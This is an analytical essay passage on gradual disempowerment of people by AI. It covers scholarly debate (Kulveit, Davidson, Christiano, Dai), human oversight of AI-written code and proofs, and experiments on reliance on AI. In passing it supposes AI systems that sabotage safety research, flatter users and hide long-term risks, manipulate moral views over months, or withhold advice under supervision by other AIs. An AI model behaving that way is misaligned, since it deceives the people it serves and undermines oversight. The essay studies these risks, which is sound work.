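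A firm whose managers check every purchase may lose out to one that lets AI buy immediately. A firm can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, while a human specialist takes years to train. Employers also have to pay social security contributions and follow safety rules for human workers, and they have few such obligations for AI. Each firm can therefore have a good reason to replace people even if no firm wants the overall result.

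Governments face similar pressure from other governments, and they depend on citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues note that "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue, have less need to answer to their citizens. The same could be true of a state that lived on taxes from AI companies. If it also used AI to draft and interpret its laws, they might become too complicated for citizens to follow without AI. A standard two-page lease would protect tenants from this, but legislators would have to want one, and they might be relying on AI to tell them what the existing law says.

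Culture bears most directly on what people see, and it gives them a reason to reach each other through AI regardless of how complicated factories become. AI can offer patience and affection to people who struggle to get enough of either from others. Once many conversations, jokes and stories pass through AI systems, people who avoid AI will miss them. Kulveit and colleagues expect that people may eventually need AI to access some parts of culture, much as they now need lawyers to deal with the courts.

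AI intermediaries would then choose, interpret and adapt much of what people read and watch. Human writers might start writing for these intermediaries, as some already do for the algorithms that recommend social media posts. Kulveit and colleagues don't think this is obviously bad. They compare it with the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which have more tools and a wider audience than before but little influence within the modern states around them. People might likewise make more art than ever but have little say in where culture as a whole is going.

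The losses could also reinforce each other. A company that replaces its workers with AI makes more money and spends some of it on lobbying and advertising. This brings looser rules and a friendlier public, which let it replace more workers. Attempts to fix one loss can also cause another. If the state pays an income to people who no longer earn wages, it gains power over them just as it stops needing their taxes. If it protects them from manipulative AI content, officials get to decide what everyone may see.

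This explains why a society might keep moving in a direction that few of its members chose, but Kulveit and colleagues don't estimate how strong the pressures are. Their argument is also about influence, which people can lose without dealing with the world mainly through AI. Citizens of a rentier state may read printed newspapers and talk to human officials and still have no say in how they are governed.

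### Would people notice and push back?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse and describe a society that slides toward catastrophe without serious opposition. People react to what they believe is happening. If enough customers believe that a sound bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Fear of AI could similarly produce strikes, bans or new political parties long before AI can do what people fear. Jedlička calls this kind of rupture a "social singularity" because the expectation of powerful AI would cause it, possibly before such AI exists.

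He overstates the omission a little. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether the state, the market and culture could correct one another, and argue that these corrections can backfire. But he is right that they spend little time on organised resistance. His own paper doesn't show that resistance would succeed. He lists ways the future could branch or reverse without saying how likely any of them is. One of his mechanisms, people's attachment to AI, could work against resistance.

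Tom Davidson makes a more detailed criticism in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he describes as very rough notes. He accepts that people may stop earning wages, but argues that some will still own shares, land and data centres, and that AI can invest for them. If AI systems have no money of their own, people's spending decides what gets made. AI might produce nearly all films and news, but it would have to produce what human customers want. Davidson doesn't mind if people can't engage with much of culture without AI's help.

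He also expects people to learn from each other's mistakes, by seeing that someone exploited by AI entertainment is doing badly and copying people who are flourishing instead. This could work for a teenager who stops sleeping because of an app. It would work less well when a false belief does its holder no harm. If a comfortable investor is wrong about how much control his AI adviser leaves him, others won't see him doing badly, so they won't learn to avoid his mistake.

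Davidson thinks the convincing versions of the argument either require AI with the wrong goals or end with a few people holding power, rather than everyone losing it. The leaders of a handful of countries and companies could ask truthful AI advisers what was coming, and these leaders would be few enough to strike a deal. He guesses that extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI is about ten times more likely than everyone losing power while AI does what its makers intend. He adds that if AI is trustworthy and more competent than people, refusing to hand decisions over to it could be a grave mistake.

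Kulveit replied that this treats people's wants as fixed, when culture largely creates them, so whoever makes most of the culture can change what customers ask for. His example was anonymous accounts that influence right-wing political discussion in the United States and are run by people in India and Pakistan with very little money. Davidson answered that people will own the AI systems that make culture, and so will still control this influence. But owners don't always want what is good for the audience. One of Kulveit's co-authors pointed out that people already produce clickbait for money, and that companies would compete to have their AI produce more of it.

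They also disagree about what it means to hold power. Kulveit noted that British tax officials collect money in the king's name, but the king has very little say in how the government spends it. He expects AI in a ministry to serve the ministry, whatever the minister would prefer. Another participant objected that British kings knew they were losing power. Parliament's side fought and executed Charles I, and James II lost his throne. This is a good objection to the idea that rulers would lose power without noticing, but it is less reassuring for ordinary citizens, who don't command armies.

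Davidson's favoured outcome would give most people little more control over what they see than the outcome he doubts. If a few owners keep control of the AI systems that choose everyone's news, people remain in charge, but almost none of them have a say in the news they see.

### AI that reads messages first

People could respond to manipulative content by having their own AI read everything first, and Christiano expects something like this. In a comment on his story about the automated factory, Wei Dai, who also writes about AI safety, asked how people would avoid hostile messages without cutting themselves off from everyone they don't already trust.

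Christiano answered that he would ignore most messages from strangers. Automated systems would identify the intended effect of each of the rest, and he would use that to decide whether to read it and how to respond. Senders might have to put down a deposit or accept legal liability, so that they would be penalised for a manipulative message even if his systems recognised it too late.

The argument that these systems could keep up with attackers is that recognising manipulation should take about as much sophistication as producing it. An attacker's AI might write a thousand messages and send the one most likely to change the reader's mind for bad reasons. To choose it, the AI has to predict how the reader will react, and an equally capable AI on the reader's side can make the same prediction.

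A person's AI can help them resist a fraudulent investment offer by recognizing that it frightens people into paying quickly, checking the company's accounts and explaining the trick. But the AI must be as good as the attacker's, and it must work for the person using it. A free filter from a company that also sells advertising might meet neither condition. Christiano accepts that some people will be more careful than others, and that the most easily manipulated may for a time "drop out" of influencing the future. That would be a serious problem if they made up much of the electorate.

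Dai had in mind a different attack, in which an AI pretends to have an ordinary, friendly conversation about what is right, over months if necessary, to bring someone round to a particular moral view. The AI could do this without threats or invented facts, by relying on a philosophical mistake that neither the person nor their own AI can detect, because nobody has worked out which kinds of philosophical reasoning reliably lead to the truth.

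One possible filter would learn what Dai normally says and treat anything unusual as a sign that somebody has manipulated him. But people also change their minds for good reasons. If Dai came to a surprising moral conclusion by himself and wanted to tell Christiano, Dai's AI might warn him that Christiano's AI would treat this as a sign of manipulation and could block him. Dai might then decide to keep quiet. Moral progress would depend more on what the filters treat as normal and let through than on what people think.

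Such a mistake could become permanent. If the filters work from a poor model of good reasoning, people need to talk to one another to improve it. But any proposal to change the filters could be an attack, so the filters may block it. This is epistemic lock-in, where people can't correct an error because the systems that contain it also control the conversations that would reveal it. A biased newspaper rarely has this effect, since its readers can discuss it with people who read something else.

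Christiano replied that a filter should judge a message by its effects, not by whether its sender has been manipulated. He began with a simple case in which a reader's AI guesses what she would conclude after ideal reflection. An attacker sends her a message to distort the judgment she reports now and so, indirectly, the AI's guess. If the AI knows everything the attacker knows, the attacker can't predictably shift that guess in any direction.

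Suppose a person rates a moral proposal at 50 out of 100, then reads a message and raises her rating to 70. If her AI knows that this message adds 20 points to anyone's rating whether or not the proposal is any good, it can ignore the increase. This only protects decisions that the AI makes for her. She will still rate the proposal at 70 unless the AI also persuades her that she was misled.

Real conversations are harder, as Christiano recognised. Suppose half the things an honest person might say next would favour the proposal. An attacker's AI drafts several replies each time and sends one in favour. Ten favourable replies in a row would happen by chance in only about one in a thousand conversations, so the reader's AI has reason to be suspicious. But perhaps the proposal is right, and an honest person would also have kept finding reasons for it. Only the attacker knows which drafts it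 discarded. Christiano thought this difficulty arises only when the right answer depends on things other people know but the reader and her AI don't, or when the AI has a reason to defer to other people's judgment.

Christiano had relied on a broader kind of parity two years earlier. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) supposes that for any strategy an AI with the wrong goals could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people could use a comparable one and gain about as much influence. Filters that keep up with attackers would be one example. Dai objected here too. He argued that people make mistakes an ideal strategist would avoid, and that an AI that respects their wishes may repeat them. In particular, people may not understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it.

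Christiano answered that the AI would act on what its user would want on reflection, so she wouldn't have to understand the strategy herself. Dai thought Christiano described the user's wishes narrowly when arguing that such an AI was safe and broadly when arguing that it could compete. Christiano agreed that parity could also fail if people handed their resources to an AI with the wrong goals because it seemed a good idea at the time. People could choose a bad filter for the same reason.

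By the end of their exchange about messages, Christiano and Dai agreed more about ordinary manipulation than about moral argument. Christiano wanted to postpone difficult moral questions until the most dangerous period of technological change was over, and to have AI systems disregard untrusted messages as evidence about what is good until then. Dai worried about people who would keep arguing in the meantime. Christiano shared some of this worry, and was more concerned about whether people would really suspend such arguments than about whether they could trust each other again afterwards.

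Dai has the better case, because some moral questions can't wait. Legislators may have to decide during that period whether AI systems can own property or have rights, and those decisions would affect who controls the filters later. On Christiano's argument, people would still be much safer from fraud and threats than without a filter. He thought the problem was not especially hard in principle, but possibly too hard for civilisation to cope with.

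### Better information could spread too

AI could also make people better judges of what they see. A forecasting system can publish thousands of dated predictions, and anybody can later count how many came true. Few newspaper columnists offer a record that can be checked this way. Another system could trace a quotation back to the original recording and show where somebody cut it. A minister with ten minutes before a vote could get an AI briefing on the best evidence against her view, which her staff might hesitate to give her.

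Improvements of this kind can build on each other. People who can see which forecaster is reliable will pay for it, and its makers can then afford to improve it. Davidson describes a similar loop in AI development. If AI systems are trustworthy enough to help researchers make the next generation more trustworthy, that generation can help even more. If they aren't, the research makes little progress because the systems either sabotage it or have no motive to do it well.

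He also imagined how things might go wrong, and found the scenario more convincing than he had expected. In it, people prefer AI that flatters them and plays down distant risks. A minority still pays for truthful AI, but other companies deny that it is any more truthful, and most people ignore the careful studies showing that it is. The popular systems remain accurate about anything their users can easily check, and mislead them mainly about the long-term future, which no one can check yet.

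Truthful advice might not be enough even if everyone had it. A co-author of Kulveit's has asked whether people find it easier or harder to cooperate as they all become cleverer. He imagined several states in an arms race, each with a brilliant AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to the race, or each might look for a way to commit its state first and force the others to give in. He said he wasn't certain which to expect.

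The AI adviser might also be controlled by someone other than the person it advises. Another contributor to the debate imagined asking a wise AI whether people were gradually losing power. The AI says yes, and that the remedy is a massive reform of the government. It then politely declines to discuss how to bring that about and offers some mental health advice, because other AI systems loyal to the government are supervising it.

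Competition between advisers would help most where customers can compare results. A farmer can try two weather services for a month and keep the better one, but she has no such test for two AI systems that disagree about whether her grandchildren will have any say in how they are governed.

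## Places where machines already do most of the activity

Computers have done most of the trading on American stock exchanges for more than fifteen years, and at some companies AI now writes most of the new code. If the argument from complexity is right, people who work in these places should be losing track of what the machines do and turning to AI to find out. We can check this by looking at what tools they use to follow the machines and whether those tools are AI.

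### Stock markets

On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within about half an hour. The staff of two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, explained this "flash crash" in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. At 2:32 p.m., a fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, tied to the S&P 500 share index. The program was set to sell an amount equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

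High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of these contracts and quickly sold them on to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster even as the price fell. The exchange's software then paused trading in the contract for five seconds, and the price began to recover. Meanwhile, more than 20,000 trades in individual shares and funds went through at prices over 60% above or below those of moments earlier.

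The regulators published their explanation on 30 September 2010, almost five months later, and it was incomplete. It doesn't mention Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London. In April 2015, US prosecutors charged him with placing large orders that he meant to cancel, which can mislead other traders about where the price is heading.

People worked all this out without AI, using order records, interviews and ordinary statistics. But the machines were fairly simple. The selling program's rule can be stated in one sentence, and nobody can summarise a language model's decisions that way.

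*Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (Johnson, Zhao and colleagues, 2013) reports 18,520 very short crashes and spikes in share prices between January 2006 and February 2011, or about 14 per trading day. In a crash, a price ticked down at least ten times in a row and lost more than 0.8% in under 1.5 seconds. A spike was the same movement upwards. For comparison, the paper notes that a chess grandmaster needs about 0.65 seconds just to realise that she is in trouble.

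Johnson and colleagues suspect that crowds of competing algorithms caused these events. However, a single large sell order that uses up all the nearby buy orders can also push a price down ten ticks in a row, so the count alone doesn't show that algorithms were reacting to each other. It does show that prices often move too fast for anyone to intervene. An AI that explained events as they happened wouldn't help, because the crash would be over before a trader could read the explanation. The trader can only let a machine act for her or have the exchange slow trading down.

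American regulators chose to slow trading down. Since 2013, exchanges have had to reject trades in a share at prices too far from its average price over the previous five minutes, and they pause trading if the price stays at the limit. Trading in all shares stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, which happened four times in March 2020. In 2012 the Securities and Exchange Commission also ordered the exchanges to build a single record of every order, so that investigators would no longer have to piece together files from each exchange. Investigators may come to search this record with AI, but the pauses work without it. A saver with a pension doesn't need AI either, because she sees only a statement of her balance.

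### Software

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code. *When AI builds itself* reports that Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its products in May 2026. Both companies reported their own figures, and both sell AI that writes code. The figures also don't show how much of the thinking AI did, since an engineer may have described exactly what she wanted before the AI wrote any code.

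*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software firm from January 2024 to April 2026, using records the firm let outsiders study. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer told the developers to double their output with AI within a year. The researchers counted pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that a colleague traditionally reads before they are added. By April 2026 the firm labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored, and the average active developer was producing about twice as many as in early 2025.

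The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. People reviewed 89% of pull requests before the change and 68% after it, while AI reviewed about 19% before and about 84% after. The table converts these percentages into approximate counts, starting from 100 pull requests before the change.

| Pull requests | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
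| All | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed it | 89 | 211 |
| A person wrote a comment on it | 39 | 65 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
| An AI reviewed it | 19 | 260 |

People were reviewing more code than before and commenting on more of it, but the number of changes nobody looked at grew about ninefold. Many human reviews also became cursory. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

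In this company, AI was becoming the main way of checking AI's work, as Christiano predicted, but the cause was a shortage of time. Nothing in the study suggests that engineers would have failed to understand the 99 unreviewed changes, and the company could have restored human review by hiring reviewers or merging fewer changes. That may become harder. AI had its largest effect on output in code begun since 2022 and little measurable effect in older code, so new parts of the product may be built without any engineer knowing them well.

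The code didn't obviously get worse. Developers undid about the same share of changes as before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The researchers take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but their measures would miss faults no one has noticed yet and code that becomes expensive to maintain. The firm was unusually keen on AI and put no limit on what developers spent on it, so most companies have probably moved more slowly.

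Unlike the firm's engineers, its customers never read the code, even when people wrote it. They use the product through menus and buttons.

### Mathematics

Mathematicians also have more machine output than they can read. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts containing 372 groups of results from an unreleased AI model, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems. Nearly every result came from a single AI agent responding to a single prompt. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27%.

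OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the day after releasing them because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The company also revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*. Leech and colleagues consider repairs of this kind normal in research mathematics.

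The manuscripts also vary in how well they are written. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) collects several mathematicians' reactions. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI garbage and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. Hector Pasten, in Chile, found that the ones he looked at cited other people's work better than Bauerschmidt's comments suggest. Melissa Lee of Monash University described a colleague who couldn't understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems.

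### How to trust a proof without reading it

Nobody has to understand a proof to find out whether it is correct if a proof checker can examine it. Many of OpenAI's results come with proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Checking one takes three steps:

1. Someone writes the theorem's statement in Lean.
2. A person or an AI writes a proof in Lean, in which every step has to follow from definitions, axioms or earlier results.
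3. A small program, the kernel, goes through the proof by fixed rules and accepts or rejects it.

In Lean, a statement is a "type" T, its proof is a "term" t, and the kernel only checks whether t has type T.

Checking is much easier than discovering. It takes some effort to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633, but anyone who is told they are 89 and 97 can check by multiplying them, wherever the answer came from. In the same way, the kernel rejects a false step no matter who wrote it, so people don't have to trust the AI that produced the proof.

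They do have to trust the kernel, but it is short. *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory* (2026) puts it at about 5,000 lines of code, which a person can read. The proofs can be far longer. *A Lean Formalization of Hamilton's Three-Manifold Theorem* (2026), on a result in geometry, comes with 1,945,081 lines of Lean. At ten seconds a line, reading them would take well over two years of full-time work. The project relies instead on the kernel, reports that list every assumption behind the theorem, and checks for unfinished steps. The reports and checks matter because Lean lets an author leave a gap in a proof or add an axiom, and a false axiom can prove anything.

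In *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026), which uses AI to design computer hardware, no person reviews any proof. Review covers only whether the proof checker's kernel accepted the proof and whether the statement it proves is the one people intended.

The second part still needs a person. Goldbach's conjecture, unproved for centuries, says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose someone writes it in Lean but mistakenly defines "prime" to include every odd number. Then every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two "primes", 1 and another odd number. The kernel would accept a very short, valid proof, but not of Goldbach's conjecture. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), a large collaboration that used Lean, says that human review is the only check against mistakes of this kind.

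On 10 October 2026, Leech and colleagues reported that 42% of OpenAI's results had a complete Lean proof, but nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Infobae still put the share at about 42% at the end of November, which leaves more than 200 of the 372 groups without a complete proof in Lean. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be right or repairable and worries mainly about those that Lean hasn't checked.

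Checking that a statement matches what people meant should take much less time than reading the proof, though it may require looking up a long chain of definitions. An AI could help with this check too. In *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), an AI assistant helped write the Lean code, but the researchers reviewed the statements themselves. If people leave that review to AI as well, they will again be trusting AI, at the one step the kernel can't check.

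### Knowing that a theorem is true, and knowing why

A checked proof may also differ from the one that people read. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a wrong proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof wrongly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original equals 1. When they asked the chatbot to write this argument in Lean, it used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a different proof, which Lean accepted. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted a proof might conclude that the original argument was sound.

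They found the same kind of mismatch in OpenAI's most famous result. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. It published a paper and a Lean proof. At one point the paper claims to control a quantity using four more derivatives (rates of change) of the input than of the output, but the corresponding Lean code needs five. Elsewhere, the paper and the code prove different bounds by different arguments.

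Bastounis and colleagues argue that Lean's verification covers the theorem and the formal proof, but that the paper needs the same scrutiny as any other. They don't claim the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, OpenAI responded that its models may have found two distinct proofs. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no algorithm can translate every mathematical text faithfully, because resolving the ambiguities in ordinary mathematical writing is harder than any problem a computer can solve in general. This result is about all possible texts, so an AI could still translate most real papers well. Human translators make mistakes too.

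A Lean proof may be enough for someone who only wants to know whether a theorem is true. Mathematicians usually also want to know why, so that they can use the idea elsewhere. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the new ideas in the 372 results could do all sorts of new things with them. He sees this as a reason to keep human understanding central, unless people are happy to let AI understand and apply the ideas too. A mathematician who can't get through a manuscript will probably ask an AI to explain it. She then relies on Lean's kernel, a 5,000-line program, to know that the theorem is true and on the AI to know why, but the kernel doesn't check the AI's explanation.

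This is an important exception to the argument from complexity. Machines do the work, and people may be unable to follow it, but the checker that lets them trust the result is not AI. The checker is also better than a price or a label in one respect, because anyone can run it again and get the same answer.

The exception has limits. In *AI with Authority*, the kernel checks the step from a chip's specification to its design files, but other (non-AI) software has to check some later steps because no general tool translates hardware code into Lean. Outside mathematics and computing, people often can't state exactly what they want. A city could ask for proof that a program computes rents according to a formula, but not that the formula is fair.

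Developers can also withhold a proof. In late October, OpenAI said its model had solved part of another famous problem by proving that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. The Hindustan Times reports that the proof is 1,147 pages long and that OpenAI is keeping it private while five physicists decide what to do with it. Other mathematicians therefore cannot check it, with or without AI.

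### The web

The usual estimates of how much web traffic is automated come mostly from companies that sell protection against bots. Imperva put the share at 51% in 2024. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of websites, put it at about 30% in 2025. The two companies see different websites and identify bots in different ways, and neither figure covers the whole web. Most bots aren't AI agents. They include programs that index pages for search engines and programs that try to log in with stolen passwords.

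Estimates of AI-written text vary even more. Graphite, a search-marketing firm, ran a detector on a sample of 65,000 English-language articles and concluded that AI had been writing about half of new ones since late 2024. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that AI wrote all or part of about 9% of American newspaper articles.

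These are shares of what gets published, which can be very different from what people read. Graphite also looked at the articles that appeared in Google's search results and found that people had written 86% of them. If a website publishes 1,000 AI-written product guides that nobody opens, the machine-written share of the web rises, but how people learn about the world hardly changes. Search engines keep much of the AI-written text out of view, although they now use a good deal of AI themselves.

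Readers can follow an AI-written article as easily as any other, but they often can't tell whether a person or an AI wrote it. Researchers use AI to make this distinction, since the detectors behind these estimates are trained on examples of human and machine writing. A detector that mistakes 4% of human articles for AI would give an estimate of 4% even if AI had written none of them. That error would matter far more to an estimate of 9% than to one of half.

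Marchal and colleagues are more concerned about the future, when they expect people to rely on AI agents that get their information from other AI agents. They warn that human review of what the agents produce could become obsolete. They also imagine agents that reorganise archives and so affect which records people can still find and read. Even a historian who searched such an archive directly would have trouble avoiding the AI's influence, because the AI would have organised the records. These are forecasts, and none of the estimates of traffic or text measures how close they are to happening.

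### Agents that deal with other agents

Markets in which AI agents buy from other AI agents are still mostly experiments. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulation built by Microsoft researchers, AI agents search for businesses, ask questions, negotiate and pay on behalf of invented customers, while other agents answer for the businesses. The best models made close to the best possible purchases when the search gave them good options, but did much worse as the market grew. All the models also tended to accept the first proposal they received, so replying quickly gave a business ten to thirty times the advantage that a better offer did. A real customer might never learn that a better offer had arrived a moment later, though the study can't show what people would notice because its customers were simulated.

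Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes how 69 employees at the company's San Francisco office let Claude trade their belongings for them in December 2025. Each had a budget of $100 and spent under ten minutes telling Claude what they wanted to sell and buy and how it should bargain. The agents then posted offers, haggled and closed deals without consulting the employees, and one bought a man a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. In the market whose deals counted, the agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

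The company ran four copies of the market at once. In two, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person was equally likely to get Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Only one market, an all-Opus one, led to real exchanges. The participants didn't know which market was real or how the markets differed.

People represented by Opus completed about two more deals on average than those represented by Haiku, a weaker model. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. A broken folding bicycle sold for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did, with the same buyer and seller both times.

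People mostly didn't notice a difference between the deals made by Opus and those made by Haiku. On a scale where 4 means fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Anthropic also showed participants what their agents had bought and sold in all four markets and asked them to rank the results. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results. If all 28 had chosen at random, a split at least this favourable to Opus would occur about one time in six.

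The differences were small for any one person, and people may have cared more about which things they got than about a few dollars. Still, the differences should have been fairly easy to notice, because the goods were familiar, the participants worked at an AI company, and they could see the weaker agent's results next to the stronger one's. A customer in an ordinary shop would see only one price. Telling the agent to bargain harder wouldn't have helped much, since aggressive instructions made no statistically significant difference once Anthropic accounted for people's asking prices.

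Office workers can sell each other a bicycle without help, so nobody needed AI here. They used agents because Anthropic invited them to, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. They relied on the agents but showed no sign of depending on them, and everyone involved could understand the market. Anthropic didn't run a fifth market in which the staff haggled for themselves, so the trial doesn't show whether the people with Haiku agents would have done better on their own.

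## Experiments that give people an AI assistant and then take it away

Anthropic's marketplace trial had no group that haggled without AI. Researchers can include such a comparison by randomly assigning some people to work with an AI and others to work without one, then testing everyone without AI. Random assignment should make the groups alike at the start, so a difference in test results probably comes from the AI.

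Such experiments can measure three outcomes that people often treat as one: further use of the assistant, failure to learn a new skill, and loss of an old one. For example, a woman who moves to Lisbon and uses a translation app on her first day may use it again on her second. If she uses it all year, she may never learn Portuguese. If she already spoke Portuguese when she arrived but relies on the app instead for ten years, she may forget how to speak it.

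A low score after using AI doesn't show that anyone lost a skill. Suppose everyone starts at 40 points. If people who practise alone reach 60 and people who practise with AI reach 45, the AI group is 15 points behind but has still improved. To show a loss, a researcher has to test the same people before and after on equally hard tasks and find that their scores fell.

### Looking things up leads to more looking up

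Psychologists asked these questions about search engines first. *Google Effects on Memory* (Sparrow, Liu and Wegner, 2011) describes four experiments. In one, people typed 40 trivia statements into a computer. Half the people believed the computer would save the statements, and half believed it would erase them. Those who expected it to erase them later recalled about 30% of the statements, while the others recalled about 20%. In another experiment, people remembered which folder held a statement more often (49%) than the statement itself (23%), but they got a reminder word only when naming the folder.

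A third experiment tested whether hard questions make people think of computers. After a set of trivia questions, participants named the colour of words on a screen. After hard questions, they took 712 milliseconds for computer words and 591 for general words, as if the computer words distracted them. In a replication published in 2018, Camerer and colleagues found no significant effect, either in their first 104 participants or after enlarging the group to 234.

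Sparrow objected that the replication showed each word too often, used outdated computer terms and changed a memory task that participants did at the same time. *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a "Google Stroop effect"* describes another attempt, with 117 people in Germany, that took these objections into account. The main analysis covered 89 of the participants, and the data were five times more likely if the effect didn't exist than if it did.

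Neither replication included the experiment on saved and erased statements. *Saved information is remembered less well than deleted information* (Schooler and Storm, 2021) reproduced that experiment's effect, but only when a practice round had shown participants that the computer really saved their work. People may try less hard to remember once they have reason to trust the computer.

In a study first published in 2016, Benjamin Storm, Sean Stone and Aaron Benjamin had one group answer hard trivia questions from memory and another look up the answers. Both groups then got easier questions and could use Google. The people who had searched before were more likely to search again, according to UC Santa Cruz's *the more you Google, the more likely you are to keep Googling* (2016). They were more likely to do so even when they had to get up from a sofa to use an old, slow iPod. Of those who had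 searched before, 30% didn't try to answer a single easy question from memory, according to Cision's *How the Internet is increasingly taking over human memory*.

This is good evidence that using an intermediary leads people to use it more, at least within one session. It isn't evidence that they had become less able to answer, because people don't forget easy facts in a few minutes. The searchers also had a sensible reason to keep searching, since people with the internet gave more accurate answers, as Neuroscience News' *Cognitive Offloading* points out. But the iPod result suggests that people can keep a habit even after it stops being convenient.

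### Pupils who practised with a chatbot

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024; final version in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2025), Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested nearly 1,000 pupils at a high school in Turkey. The pupils had four 90-minute mathematics sessions in autumn 2023. In each, a teacher reviewed a topic the class had already covered, the pupils practised, and then they sat a closed-book exam with problems similar to the practice problems.

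Only the practice period differed. Some classes had their textbooks and notes, some had a plain chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4, and some had a tutoring version of the same chatbot. The tutor's instructions included the correct solution to each problem, the mistakes pupils often make, and a direction to give hints without giving away the answer. The table shows average scores out of 100. Each AI group's score is the average of the group without AI plus the estimated effect of that group's chatbot.

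| Group | Practice | Exam without AI | Practice minus exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 | −3.7 |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 | 15.4 |
| Tutoring version | 64.5 | 31.7 | 32.8 |

Pupils with the plain chatbot did 48% better in practice than pupils without AI, but 17% worse in the exam. That 17% is 5.4 points on the 100-point scale, or about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores are spread). Pupils with the tutor did 127% better in practice than pupils without AI, and about the same in the exam.

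The last column only approximates D, the gap between performance with and without the AI, because the practice and exam problems weren't identical. The gap is twice as large for the tutor as for the plain chatbot, so someone who judged the two by D alone would reject the tutor, even though only the plain chatbot lowered exam scores.

The plain chatbot was right only 51% of the time when Bastani and colleagues repeatedly asked it for the answers to the practice problems. Pupils did much worse on practice problems that it tended to get wrong, but its mistakes had little or no measurable effect on their answers to the matching exam problems. Bastani and colleagues think the main problem was that pupils used the chatbot as a crutch and didn't engage with the material. If so, a more accurate chatbot wouldn't solve this and might make copying even more tempting.

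The pupils with the plain chatbot didn't think they had learned less, and those with the tutor thought they had done better in the exam than they would have without it.

Bastani and colleagues compared pupils who had practised in different ways. They found that one group had learned less than another, but didn't show that anyone got worse at mathematics.

### Adults learning to program, and students who learned more

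In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) report a trial that Anthropic ran with 52 mostly junior software engineers. All had used the programming language Python at least weekly for over a year, but none knew Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. They had 35 minutes to write two features with Trio, and only some of the engineers had an AI assistant. Then everyone took a quiz without AI.

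The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, a large gap of about 0.74 standard deviations. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be chance. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding faults in code. This is a concern for companies where engineers increasingly review code that AI wrote, because finding faults is the skill those engineers most need.

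The programming students in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) also remembered less of their work when they used AI. On one task, students with AI took an average of 5.9 minutes, compared with 11.4 for those without. Immediately after the session, 85% of the 26 students without AI could accurately recall a line of their own code, compared with 48% of the 29 students with AI. In a later quiz, 41% of the AI group couldn't recall any line, compared with 4% of the others. Forgetting code matters if its author has to repair it later, though it may not matter if nobody will touch the program again.

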